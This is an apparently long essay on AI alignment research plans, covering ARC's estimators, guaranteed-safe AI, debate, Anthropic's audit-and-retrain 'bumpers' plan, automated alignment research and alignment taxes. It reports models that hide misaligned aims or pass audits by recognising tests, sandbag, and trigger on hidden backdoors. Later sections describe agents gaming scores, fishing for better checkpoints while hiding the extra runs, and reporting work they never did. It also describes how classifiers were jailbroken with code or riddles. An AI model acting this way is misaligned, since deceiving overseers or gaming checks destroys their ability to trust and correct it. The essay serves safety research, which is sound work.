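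ARC's conjectures can turn out to be false, as one did this month. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over every budget N is infinite. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator would always make this sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) achieved this speedup for several problems in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, but they also report a counterexample to the general conjecture, found by an internal OpenAI model. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling.

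### What ARC's plan still lacks

To apply any of this to a real model, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have to detect structure as training creates it and turn that structure into advice for the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the plan, says that nobody yet fully understands any non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

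ARC wants to watch training because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights could end up scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. An observer who had recorded the structure as it formed might still succeed, but this would not help with a model whose training nobody recorded.

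The estimator also needs a description of the prompts that real users send, which are far messier than random numbers. By mid-2026, ARC had spent very little time on this problem, although it had reduced it to a series of bounded technical questions. ARC had also spent little time on how to score outcomes as good or bad, and does not expect to be able to test ideas about scoring for years.

Finally, a clever model might fool the catastrophe detector. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

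### Objections and ARC's replies

Critics of the plan, including a former ARC researcher, doubt that the explanations it requires exist. A language model given "Eiffel" will probably continue with "Tower". No fact inside the network explains why the tower has that name, so an explanation has to include the association as a brute fact about the data. But if brute facts are allowed, "this model behaves well when asked to" might count as one too, and the explanation would then not reveal that a model was only pretending.

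ARC had no clear answer to this in 2025. It now holds that brute facts may describe only the outside world, and that everything the network computes needs an explanation. It also prefers simple facts. The fact that one word follows another takes very little to state, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is an improvement because it gives ARC a well-defined test that it could fail. The test is to explain a network that works in a fully specified setting, such as a chess engine playing a known opponent, and ARC has not yet done this.

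Another worry was that a large network contains so many regularities that an algorithm searching for explanations might use up its compute on harmless ones before it reached any deception. ARC now hopes to find a single explanation, about as large as the model, that captures all the structure the model acquired in training. The estimator would work out unstructured details when a question required them. This approach avoids having to decide in advance what matters, but it is a much more ambitious goal.

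A model's failure rate can depend on facts about the world that studying the model won't reveal. For example, if a model fails only when a prompt is both hostile and false, its failure rate depends on how often real prompts are both. ARC answers that the estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own implicit knowledge, because a model planning to misbehave on some signal must have some expectation of seeing it. Critics reply that nobody has said precisely what it means for a model to "know" a probability in this sense.

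The hardest case is a trigger that no feasible search can find. In one of Christiano's examples, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a number too large for today's computers to factorise. Even a perfect estimator would give a negligible probability of failure on any distribution people could write down today. Training against so small an estimate would change nothing, and the model would still fail when somebody presented the trigger. ARC accepts that it will need a more sophisticated method for such cases.

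The 2026 work answers the complaint that ARC had no results that beat sampling, and it makes the plan easier to test. It provides much less evidence that the plan will work on trained models. ARC's leaders give the plan about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. They pursue it anyway because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

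### Guaranteed-safe AI

Another approach tries to prove something about an AI system's effects without explaining how the system works. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues called this "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI system's actions satisfy the specification according to the world model. The output is a certificate that anyone can check, such as a proof that the probability of a harmful outcome is below a stated bound.

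One kind of certificate can cover infinitely many situations with a short argument. Suppose a controller runs a power grid. The certificate is a function B that assigns each state of the grid a number, at least 0 for every state and at least 1 for dangerous ones, together with a proof that, from any state, the average value of B one step later is no higher than its current value. If the grid starts at a state where B = 0.001, the probability that it ever becomes dangerous is at most 0.1%. If the probability were higher, B would on average have risen above 0.001 by the time the grid reached danger, which the proof rules out.

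Such a function can be extremely hard to find, but it is much easier to check. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for one, and a small program that people trust can check it. If a model submitted a false proof to deceive its developers, the checker would reject it.

Engineers have made this work for conventional software. In a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even when running on a crewed helicopter. But the first proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, and the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

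AI may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, though the proofs will still depend on a world model. Electrical engineers can write good equations for a power grid, but nobody has equations for how a million people will act on a chatbot's advice, or for what an AI agent might do with an internet connection. If the world model is wrong, a proof based on it is still valid mathematics, but its guarantee may not hold in the real world. The specification has a similar weakness, because researchers would have to define "no catastrophe" precisely in the model's terms. Guaranteed-safe AI is therefore most promising for systems with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings, and least promising for the general-purpose models that worry developers most.

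### How ARIA changed course

The largest public attempt to put this approach into practice was Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began with three parts. One would build mathematical tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another, with £18 million in funding, would adapt machine-learning systems to use those tools. The last would apply the results in industry.

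In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, shortly before applications closed for a team to carry out its main phase. ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), describes how this happened. Over the previous year every leading model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple now thought that companies would soon produce many of the required abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. When Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately.

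The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, describes a toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents write formally verified software together. It would store proofs in a form designed for machines, check them in parallel and accept a new result only if its proof is valid. Other teams are working on how people can review the specifications, because once a machine checks the proofs, most of the remaining errors will be in what people chose to prove. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

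Progress in AI overtook the part of the programme that duplicated AI companies' existing work, but it did not make the mathematics obsolete. Stopping early was probably a good use of public money, though it was a loss for the original goal of international agreement on mathematical checks for powerful AI. A verified firewall would make society harder to attack, but it would not establish whether a developer's own model is safe. The programme also depends on AI agents to write the proofs, and Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

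Safeguarded AI was due to run for about three and a half years, and its plan was out of date less than halfway through. Other projects of that length probably face the same problem, particularly if they need governments or companies to adopt their results.

### Debate and other oversight schemes

Both approaches described so far require someone to define catastrophe mathematically. Debate instead relies on human judgement and is meant to extend it to questions too hard for a person to judge alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

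The case for debate comes partly from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a proof from one expert can settle problems in the class NP, which includes most puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, they can help the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class. In an early experiment, an AI judge tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% when the pixels were random to 89% when two debaters chose them.

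Real debaters are not perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this. For example, a dishonest debater might present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, when neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the error. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early trials with human debaters.

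In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version that partly solves it. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong. An estimator that can't locate an error can still lower the probability of every step slightly, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the error. The three researchers proved that an honest system can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of many small claims. Nobody knows how many important arguments meet that condition.

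A proof about the best strategy in a game is not yet a proof about a trained model. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AISI tried to connect the two with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. They argue that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing it well implies being mostly honest, that continued training will keep the agent honest in use, and that occasional errors are acceptable in its job.

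Each step relies on something that researchers have not yet established. An agent might avoid certain strategies during training, as a sandbagging model could, and the sketch relies on a guarantee against this, which does not yet exist. Human judges may make systematic mistakes, which training would teach the agent to exploit. Inputs in real use may differ from those in training. The last step excludes any job in which one wrong action could be catastrophic, so even a completed safety case of this kind would cover research assistance better than, say, control of weapons.

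Christiano also helped develop iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants, and a new model then learns to imitate the whole team. Small errors cause a similar problem here. If an answer depends on 1,000 independent sub-answers, each 99.9% reliable, all of them are right only 37% of the time.

### Serial and parallel research

Hiring more researchers helps a developer that is running late only with work that people can do side by side. Other work is serial, meaning that each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a different conjecture about curves. Andrew Wiles began working on his proof only after that, and he succeeded in 1994. A thousand more mathematicians in 1980 could not have worked on this strategy, because nobody had thought of it yet.

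A simple formula shows the effect. If a problem needs S years of serial work and P person-years of parallel work, n researchers finish in about

T = S + P/n

Suppose the serial work, S, takes 10 years and the parallel work, P, takes 300 person-years. Thirty researchers would need 20 years, 300 would need 11 and 3,000 would need 10.1. Beyond the first few hundred, extra researchers save little time, and a project that starts five years before its deadline will miss it whatever its budget. If alignment is like this, faster AI progress does more harm than good even when it brings more money and talent into safety research, because it adds parallel labour but leaves less time for serial work.

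Experiments on existing models can mostly be run in parallel, since many teams can study different behaviours at once. Theoretical work is more likely to be serial, because researchers may first need the right concepts, and a field sometimes has to work with poor ones for years before finding better ones.

ARC's programme contains both kinds of work. The search for estimators for new types of network is easy to divide, and ARC would like to give different types to different academics. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, opened part of the problem to the public, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers. Work on real data still requires too much background to give to outsiders. Deciding what to align a model to requires an understanding of both ARC's methods and the wider field, which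 few people have.

Nobody has measured S for alignment, so the strength of the argument depends on how good the guess is. A serial chain can turn out to be short if someone has a good idea early. AI systems might also shorten each step as well as add more workers, and the counterexample to ARC's conjecture suggests that they can already contribute to the theory.

### How long it might take

ARC's history gives some idea of how long this research takes. Christiano and two colleagues introduced the method of propagating cumulants in 2022. About three and a half years later, ARC published proof that the method could beat sampling on random networks, which is only part of the base case. Progress has been faster since 2025, when ARC adopted the goal of competing with sampling, so extrapolating from the earlier pace would be too pessimistic.

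Published estimates of the time needed vary widely, but they are largely for different goals. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives the shortest in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models of that time could not deceive or act coherently enough for researchers to study the relevant problems. Current models can, so Amodei expects experiments on them to teach researchers a lot quickly.

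That claim is plausible for experimental work, most of which can be done in parallel, but it is not an estimate for worst-case assurance. A developer could reduce the risk from, say, 20% to 5% by fixing the failures that experiments reveal, and still have no argument about how the system would behave on inputs nobody tried.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has the stricter goal of making the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this would take "many years of slowdown". The group does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even if AI accelerates the work. This is a judgement about the field's immaturity, and Lifland does not calculate the number of years. ARC's programme and debate both still have basic conceptual gaps,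 which supports the judgement.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, largely agrees about the time but draws a different conclusion. Bowman writes on the company's Alignment Science Blog that a definitive solution "could easily take many years" and that developers probably won't know whether they have succeeded. Because there is little regulation, competition is strong and using powerful AI has large benefits, developers can't count on being able to wait that long. Bowman therefore recommends the "bumpers" plan of catching and correcting failures as they occur, and thinks a good outcome is still likely without deep understanding.

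The people who want a long slowdown and at least one prominent researcher who does not expect one both think a definitive solution is years away. The 36 months in the earlier timing example may well be too short. With a lead time of eight years and the other numbers unchanged, the assurance would arrive almost eight years after models became dangerous.

### The possibility that these methods never scale

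Every estimate of lead time assumes that the research eventually succeeds, and it may not. Trained networks may have no explanation compact enough to use, or finding one may take far more resources than training the network did. World models may never cover the open-ended tasks for which people most want AI. In debate, honest debaters may lose on the important questions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to pursue ambitious reverse engineering of them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now works directly on practical safety problems and measures its progress by experiment. The team had more experience of attempting full understanding than almost anyone, though its change of strategy doesn't show that the goal is impossible. ARC, by contrast, believes that partial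 human understanding will not be enough and that only a complete, machine-readable explanation will do.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could have a better chance than any one alone, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. Debate, guaranteed-safe AI and ARC's estimators rely on quite different assumptions, which is an argument for funding all three. But they share one weakness, which is that people must correctly say what they want, whether by judging a debate, writing a specification or building a catastrophe detector.

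A long enough pause can make up for a late start on a method that eventually works. But the method may never work, in which case a developer that has promised to wait for it must either stop permanently or go ahead on weaker evidence. The developer should decide which it would do before it has a dangerous model and a launch date.

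## The plan to start late and let AI systems do the research

A developer can also choose weaker evidence deliberately. It would use typical-case methods to align AI systems about as capable as human experts, then have those systems do the research that worst-case assurance needs. The case for this plan is strongest if a definitive solution is many years away and human-level systems are only a year or two away. In that case, people who start on the solution now probably wouldn't finish in time, and might do more good by catching misalignment in the systems that arrive first. Refusing to use those systems also reduces safety, because they could be helping to prepare for more dangerous successors.

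### How the bumpers work

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, by Sam Bowman, describes the first half of this plan. The bumpers, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, are audits for catching a misaligned model so that developers can go back and correct it.

The developer starts with a model that has learned only to predict text and trains it with existing methods to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points, staff audit the model in many ways at once. They try to provoke bad behaviour, prompt the model outside its usual role as an assistant, and examine its internal activity for signs of hidden aims.

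When an audit gives a warning, staff look for the cause. They may read the training logs, test earlier checkpoints or trace the behaviour to particular data. Sometimes the cause is simple, such as a badly designed reward for one set of programming tasks. Staff then rewind the training as far as necessary, change whatever seems responsible and train again. Anthropic did a limited version of this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that they cheated on programming tasks, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

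The developer repeats the cycle until the audits find no more problems. It then deploys the model inside and outside the company, keeps monitoring it, and restarts the diagnosis if a serious warning appears after release. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and explain as well as it can why alignment looks intractable.

Bowman is betting that this process will end after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. The most important premise is that some known technique would reveal, in time, any misalignment serious enough to cause irreversible harm. Bowman also assumes that existing training methods can produce an aligned model, but not every time, and that developers will not soon have a theory that lets them predict which attempts will succeed. Under the plan, developers largely give up on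 "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". Bowman expects their understanding to look more like today's machine-learning engineering than like aerospace engineering.

To get past half a dozen good audits, a model would have to avoid ever revealing a harmful intention in its written reasoning or readable internal activity, even while testers manipulated its inputs and internal state. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many artificial ones. When Bowman wrote, there were essentially no known cases of natural misalignment that such thorough testing would clearly have missed. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a case that testing missed would probably have stayed unknown. Models have since got better at recognising tests and controlling their written reasoning, which makes some of these obstacles smaller. But they still sometimes mistake real systems for simulated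 ones, which would be a serious handicap for a model waiting for a real opportunity.

The chance that a misaligned model passes every audit depends heavily on how independent the audits are. Suppose each of six audits misses a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all six fail together once in a million. But if 1% of misaligned models can defeat every audit, for instance by reliably recognising when one is under way, the combined failure rate is at least 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. Bowman therefore wants researchers who know all the audits to try to build deliberately misaligned models that pass them. Success would reveal a weakness in the audits, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

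### Selection against the audits

The developer discards or retrains every model that fails the audits, so the model it finally uses has passed them. It may have passed because it is aligned, or because the audits cannot detect what is wrong with it.

A simple calculation shows how retries change the odds. Assume that aligned models always pass the audits and that the audits catch 99% of misaligned ones. If 90% of training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, that chance is about 50%. The developer doesn't know how hard alignment is, so suppose it initially considers these two cases equally likely.

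| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance that this model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| First | 1% |
| Second | 9% |
| Third | 34% |
| Fourth | 48% |

The audits are equally good in every row. What changes is that each failure suggests aligned models are hard to produce, which makes it more likely that a pass is a mistake. (False alarms would make each failure less informative, so the chance would rise more slowly.)

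Real retries can be worse than this, because staff adjust the training in response to what the audits found. Removing the cause of a problem makes the next model better, but removing only the symptom may leave it just as misaligned and harder to catch, and then the 99% no longer applies. Bowman acknowledges this and thinks the size of the problem depends on the quality and variety of the audits and on how likely misalignment was to begin with. A developer with excellent versions of every proposed audit could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening the audits much, but a handful of repeats could let a dangerous model through if the developer had only two or three audits and some bad luck.

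Bowman suggests introducing new audits late in the process. A developer could also hide one audit from the people who adjust the training, as researchers do with held-out test data. This works only until the developer uses the results for retraining, because models are then selected for passing the hidden audit as well as the others.

### The capability limit

Bowman intends the plan for early systems that match human experts in at least some important fields but are not far beyond them. Both parts of the bet are weaker for systems that reason much better than people. Existing methods may no longer produce an aligned model, in which case the cycle might never end. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might also find ways past the audits that no human tester had imagined, so passing them would be weaker evidence that it is aligned. Bowman hopes that human-level systems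 will be doing much of the safety research by the time such systems exist.

AI systems may not have long to do the research. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models boost their work about twelvefold. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at the company from accelerating further. These findings concern the speed of research and don't show that any model has passed Bowman's limit. But if the acceleration continues, the period when models can do the research and people can still audit them may last only months.

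Some critics doubt that an AI system could solve alignment without also being able to outwit the people supervising it. This seems too strong as a claim about all alignment research, since current models already do some useful work in the field. It is more plausible for the hardest parts, which no model has yet done.

### Research that people can check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defends the second half of the plan in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith proposes first building AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. Anyone who could align a superintelligence without AI help could also align these weaker systems, so this route should be no harder than working without it, and it is probably much easier. People already expect capability research to proceed this way, with each generation of AI helping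 to build the next.

Carlsmith's main concern is whether people could tell good alignment research from bad. They can check some of it by experiment or formal proof. They can judge other research, which Carlsmith calls conceptual, only by thinking and arguing about it. Conceptual research includes identifying new threats, planning an overall strategy and deciding whether a body of evidence amounts to a safety case. These questions resemble those in philosophy and political debate, and people have a much worse record of settling them than questions in the experimental sciences.

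Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first, then use a lot of it to improve how people judge the rest of the research. Automated researchers could, for instance, test different forms of AI-assisted oversight, or study whether a model trained on tasks that people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

AI systems have had their best research results on work with a clear standard of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents an alignment problem with a numerical score. A weak model labels training data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and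 reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, though another of their methods worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, noticing on the mathematics data that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without doing the task the researchers had set.

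In August, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. The best method worked on a model 4.5 times as large and beat ideas from experienced human researchers. This work is useful, but it could make the selection problem worse. Agents that improve safety scores efficiently may also find ways to do so without making the model safer. Anthropic partly addressed this by checking the best method with a separate audit that used long conversations.

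AI systems have also proved major open theorems in mathematics, and computers have checked some of the proofs. So lack of raw ability is no longer a good reason to doubt that AI could do the formal parts of alignment research.

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human technique, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous measure that ignored how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

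Both models also overstated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. In Fable 5's words, the aim was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not disclose the extra runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 did so only briefly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still fell short of its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

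In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. A reviewing agent found many of the faults the human experts later found, and never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded to its criticisms by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

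Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes. They found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

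Agents in a larger study were much less honest. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on problems from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

Models may soon overcome these weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may also have lowered its score in Epoch's test. The misleading reports are a bigger worry for the plan to start late than the failures are. An obviously bad paper wastes some time and money, but a developer that believes a false result about safety may release a dangerous model.

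### The circularity problem

Under this plan, the developer uses AI systems aligned only by typical-case methods to research worst-case assurance. If such a system has hidden aims, it could sabotage the research, and the audits that failed to detect those aims may not detect the sabotage either. The developer would be relying on the kind of evidence it wanted the research to replace.

An AI system's motives matter much less when people can check its work independently. A proof checker, for example, rejects a false proof even if the system that wrote it meant to deceive. Carlsmith thinks developers could even get experimental and formal work from a system they suspect of scheming, provided they can verify the work, stop the system from underperforming on purpose and block its other routes to harm. Carlsmith calls for this only as a temporary measure and would prefer another plan.

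The plan's circularity is hard to avoid in conceptual work. If building the first trustworthy AI researcher takes a lot of conceptual research, and people need AI help to do it, that help has to come from a system they don't yet trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that no major conceptual advance is necessary at that stage, and that the kinds of experiments researchers already do will be enough. Even then, somebody has to judge from the combined results whether the system is safe, and that judgement is partly conceptual.

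*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail without any sabotage. In the version it considers, each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. Researchers can't measure this directly, since they can't put a system in a position to cause a catastrophe and wait to see what it does. They must instead rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about safety. If people make systematic mistakes in these judgements, systems trained on their approval will learn the same mistakes.

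Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' research mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model also share training and blind spots, so a hundred of their studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

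In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but in alignment the later result might be a catastrophe. The risk also accumulates with each generation of AI systems. If each safety assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be about 60%.

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that companies face similar problems whenever they automate work that is hard to judge, and so have a strong commercial reason to solve them. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that capability researchers can usually measure what they want directly and correct their mistakes quickly, so commercial progress may depend much less on the kind of judgement that alignment needs.

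### Proof and judgement in worst-case research

Some of the remaining worst-case research is close to mathematics. AI systems can search for the certificates that guaranteed-safe AI requires, or try to prove that honesty is the best strategy in a new version of debate. They can also look for better ways to estimate the output of random networks, since researchers can check each estimate against sampling. A developer could reasonably leave much of this to later systems.

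Other parts of the research look like mathematics but rely on human judgment. Researchers can easily score an estimator for trained networks on common events, but when an event is too rare to sample, they have to trust an argument that the method still works. Experiments can show how trained debaters behave on questions with known answers, but people must judge whether the debaters will behave the same way on questions that nobody can answer.

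Open-ended judgement is hardest to avoid at the beginning and end of the research. Someone first has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, which conditions an assurance must cover and whether a world model leaves out anything important. At the end, someone has to decide whether the combined results justify using the system.

This division limits how much time AI can save. In the earlier timing example, worst-case assurance took 36 months of research and arrived 35 months late. Suppose half of that research is checkable and AI makes it ten times as fast, while the half that needs judgement takes as long as before. The research then takes 1.8 + 18 = 19.8 months. If AI also doubles the pace of capability progress, the assurance still arrives about 21 months late. If the judgement half also goes twice as fast, the delay falls to about 12 months. Speeding up the checkable half further could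 save at most another 1.8 months.

Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. People can start designing those measures, writing specifications and deciding what evidence a safety case must contain before AI systems are ready to do the research. A developer that starts this work early and leaves the proofs for later has a much better plan than one that leaves everything to its future systems.

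## Alignment tax, competition and sunk investment

Research on worst-case assurance costs money years before it produces a usable method. A developer whose current methods are cheap, familiar and apparently working can postpone that research, even after its own staff conclude that those methods won't be good enough for the next few models. Its managers may understand the danger and still find that the stronger method would cost the company more than the company itself would gain.

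### Three kinds of alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned model instead of an unaligned one. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated these three forms in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay published soon after ChatGPT's release.

A performance tax is ability that a model loses through alignment. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing that users need to get the lost performance back. If they must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If they need four answers for a tenth of their tasks, it is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts the first answer as an extra cost too.)

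The development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had added 5% to 20% to the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this expense does not depend on model size, so its share of the total shrinks as models get more expensive.

The remaining alignment tax is delay. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3 the first time and later needed about three for a comparable job. If the best models double in capability every 3.6 months, rivals' models become about 1.8 times as capable during a three-month delay. Delay, once modest at that length, is therefore probably now the largest of the three taxes for a leading developer.

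Some alignment work pays for itself by making models more useful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the smaller model did what they asked. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to adopt typical-case methods, but much less reason to pay for protection against a failure so rare that hardly any customer will see it.

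Competition makes even small alignment taxes matter. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, and Leike thought a performance tax of 10% might be prohibitive for such products. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had looser safeguards than OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and were more widely adopted, though the products also differed in other ways.

A model that does safety research inside a company doesn't have to win customers, so the company can accept a far higher performance tax on it than on a model it sells. Suppose the AI labour needed to align the next model would cost 1% of that model's development budget. If a safer but very inefficient AI researcher adds 1,000% to this cost, the total is still 11% of the budget. This is a good argument for doing safety research with the most trustworthy model available, even if it is slow and expensive.

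### Taxes measured in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent measurements come from the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. About a year later, the extra computing cost was about 1%.

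*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed to run its safety classifiers. The old version checked questions and answers separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a request through a piece of computer code or by having the model answer in riddles. The team first switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, which is harder to fool but took about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of conversations to the larger one. With other engineering improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they added detectors that use very little compute because they read internal activity the model has already computed, which brought the total reduction to a factor of 40. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than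 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

This is a large reduction for one year, and Anthropic achieved it without weakening the protection. But the engineers began with a working system that was easy to test. The evidence is still typical-case, and expert attackers outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version.

Training a model to be safe can reduce its ability to reason. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this alignment tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. If the score did not fall, the tax is zero. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training restored the safety that models had lost while learning to reason, but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two training sets it compared, the one that made models safer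 also lowered their accuracy more.

The size of the loss varies widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used an alignment method with adjustable strength. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 made two small models more truthful, but it lowered one's score on school mathematics problems from 82.2% to 65.5% and the other's only from 57.0% to 54.7%.

Much of the loss may come from the training data. Developers often take safety examples from another model or from people, and these differ in style from what the model being trained would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the examples to match the model's own style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of safety data and 21.2% with another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning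 with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss.

Oversight also costs money. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. The developer has to pay for the extra computing, a cost OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

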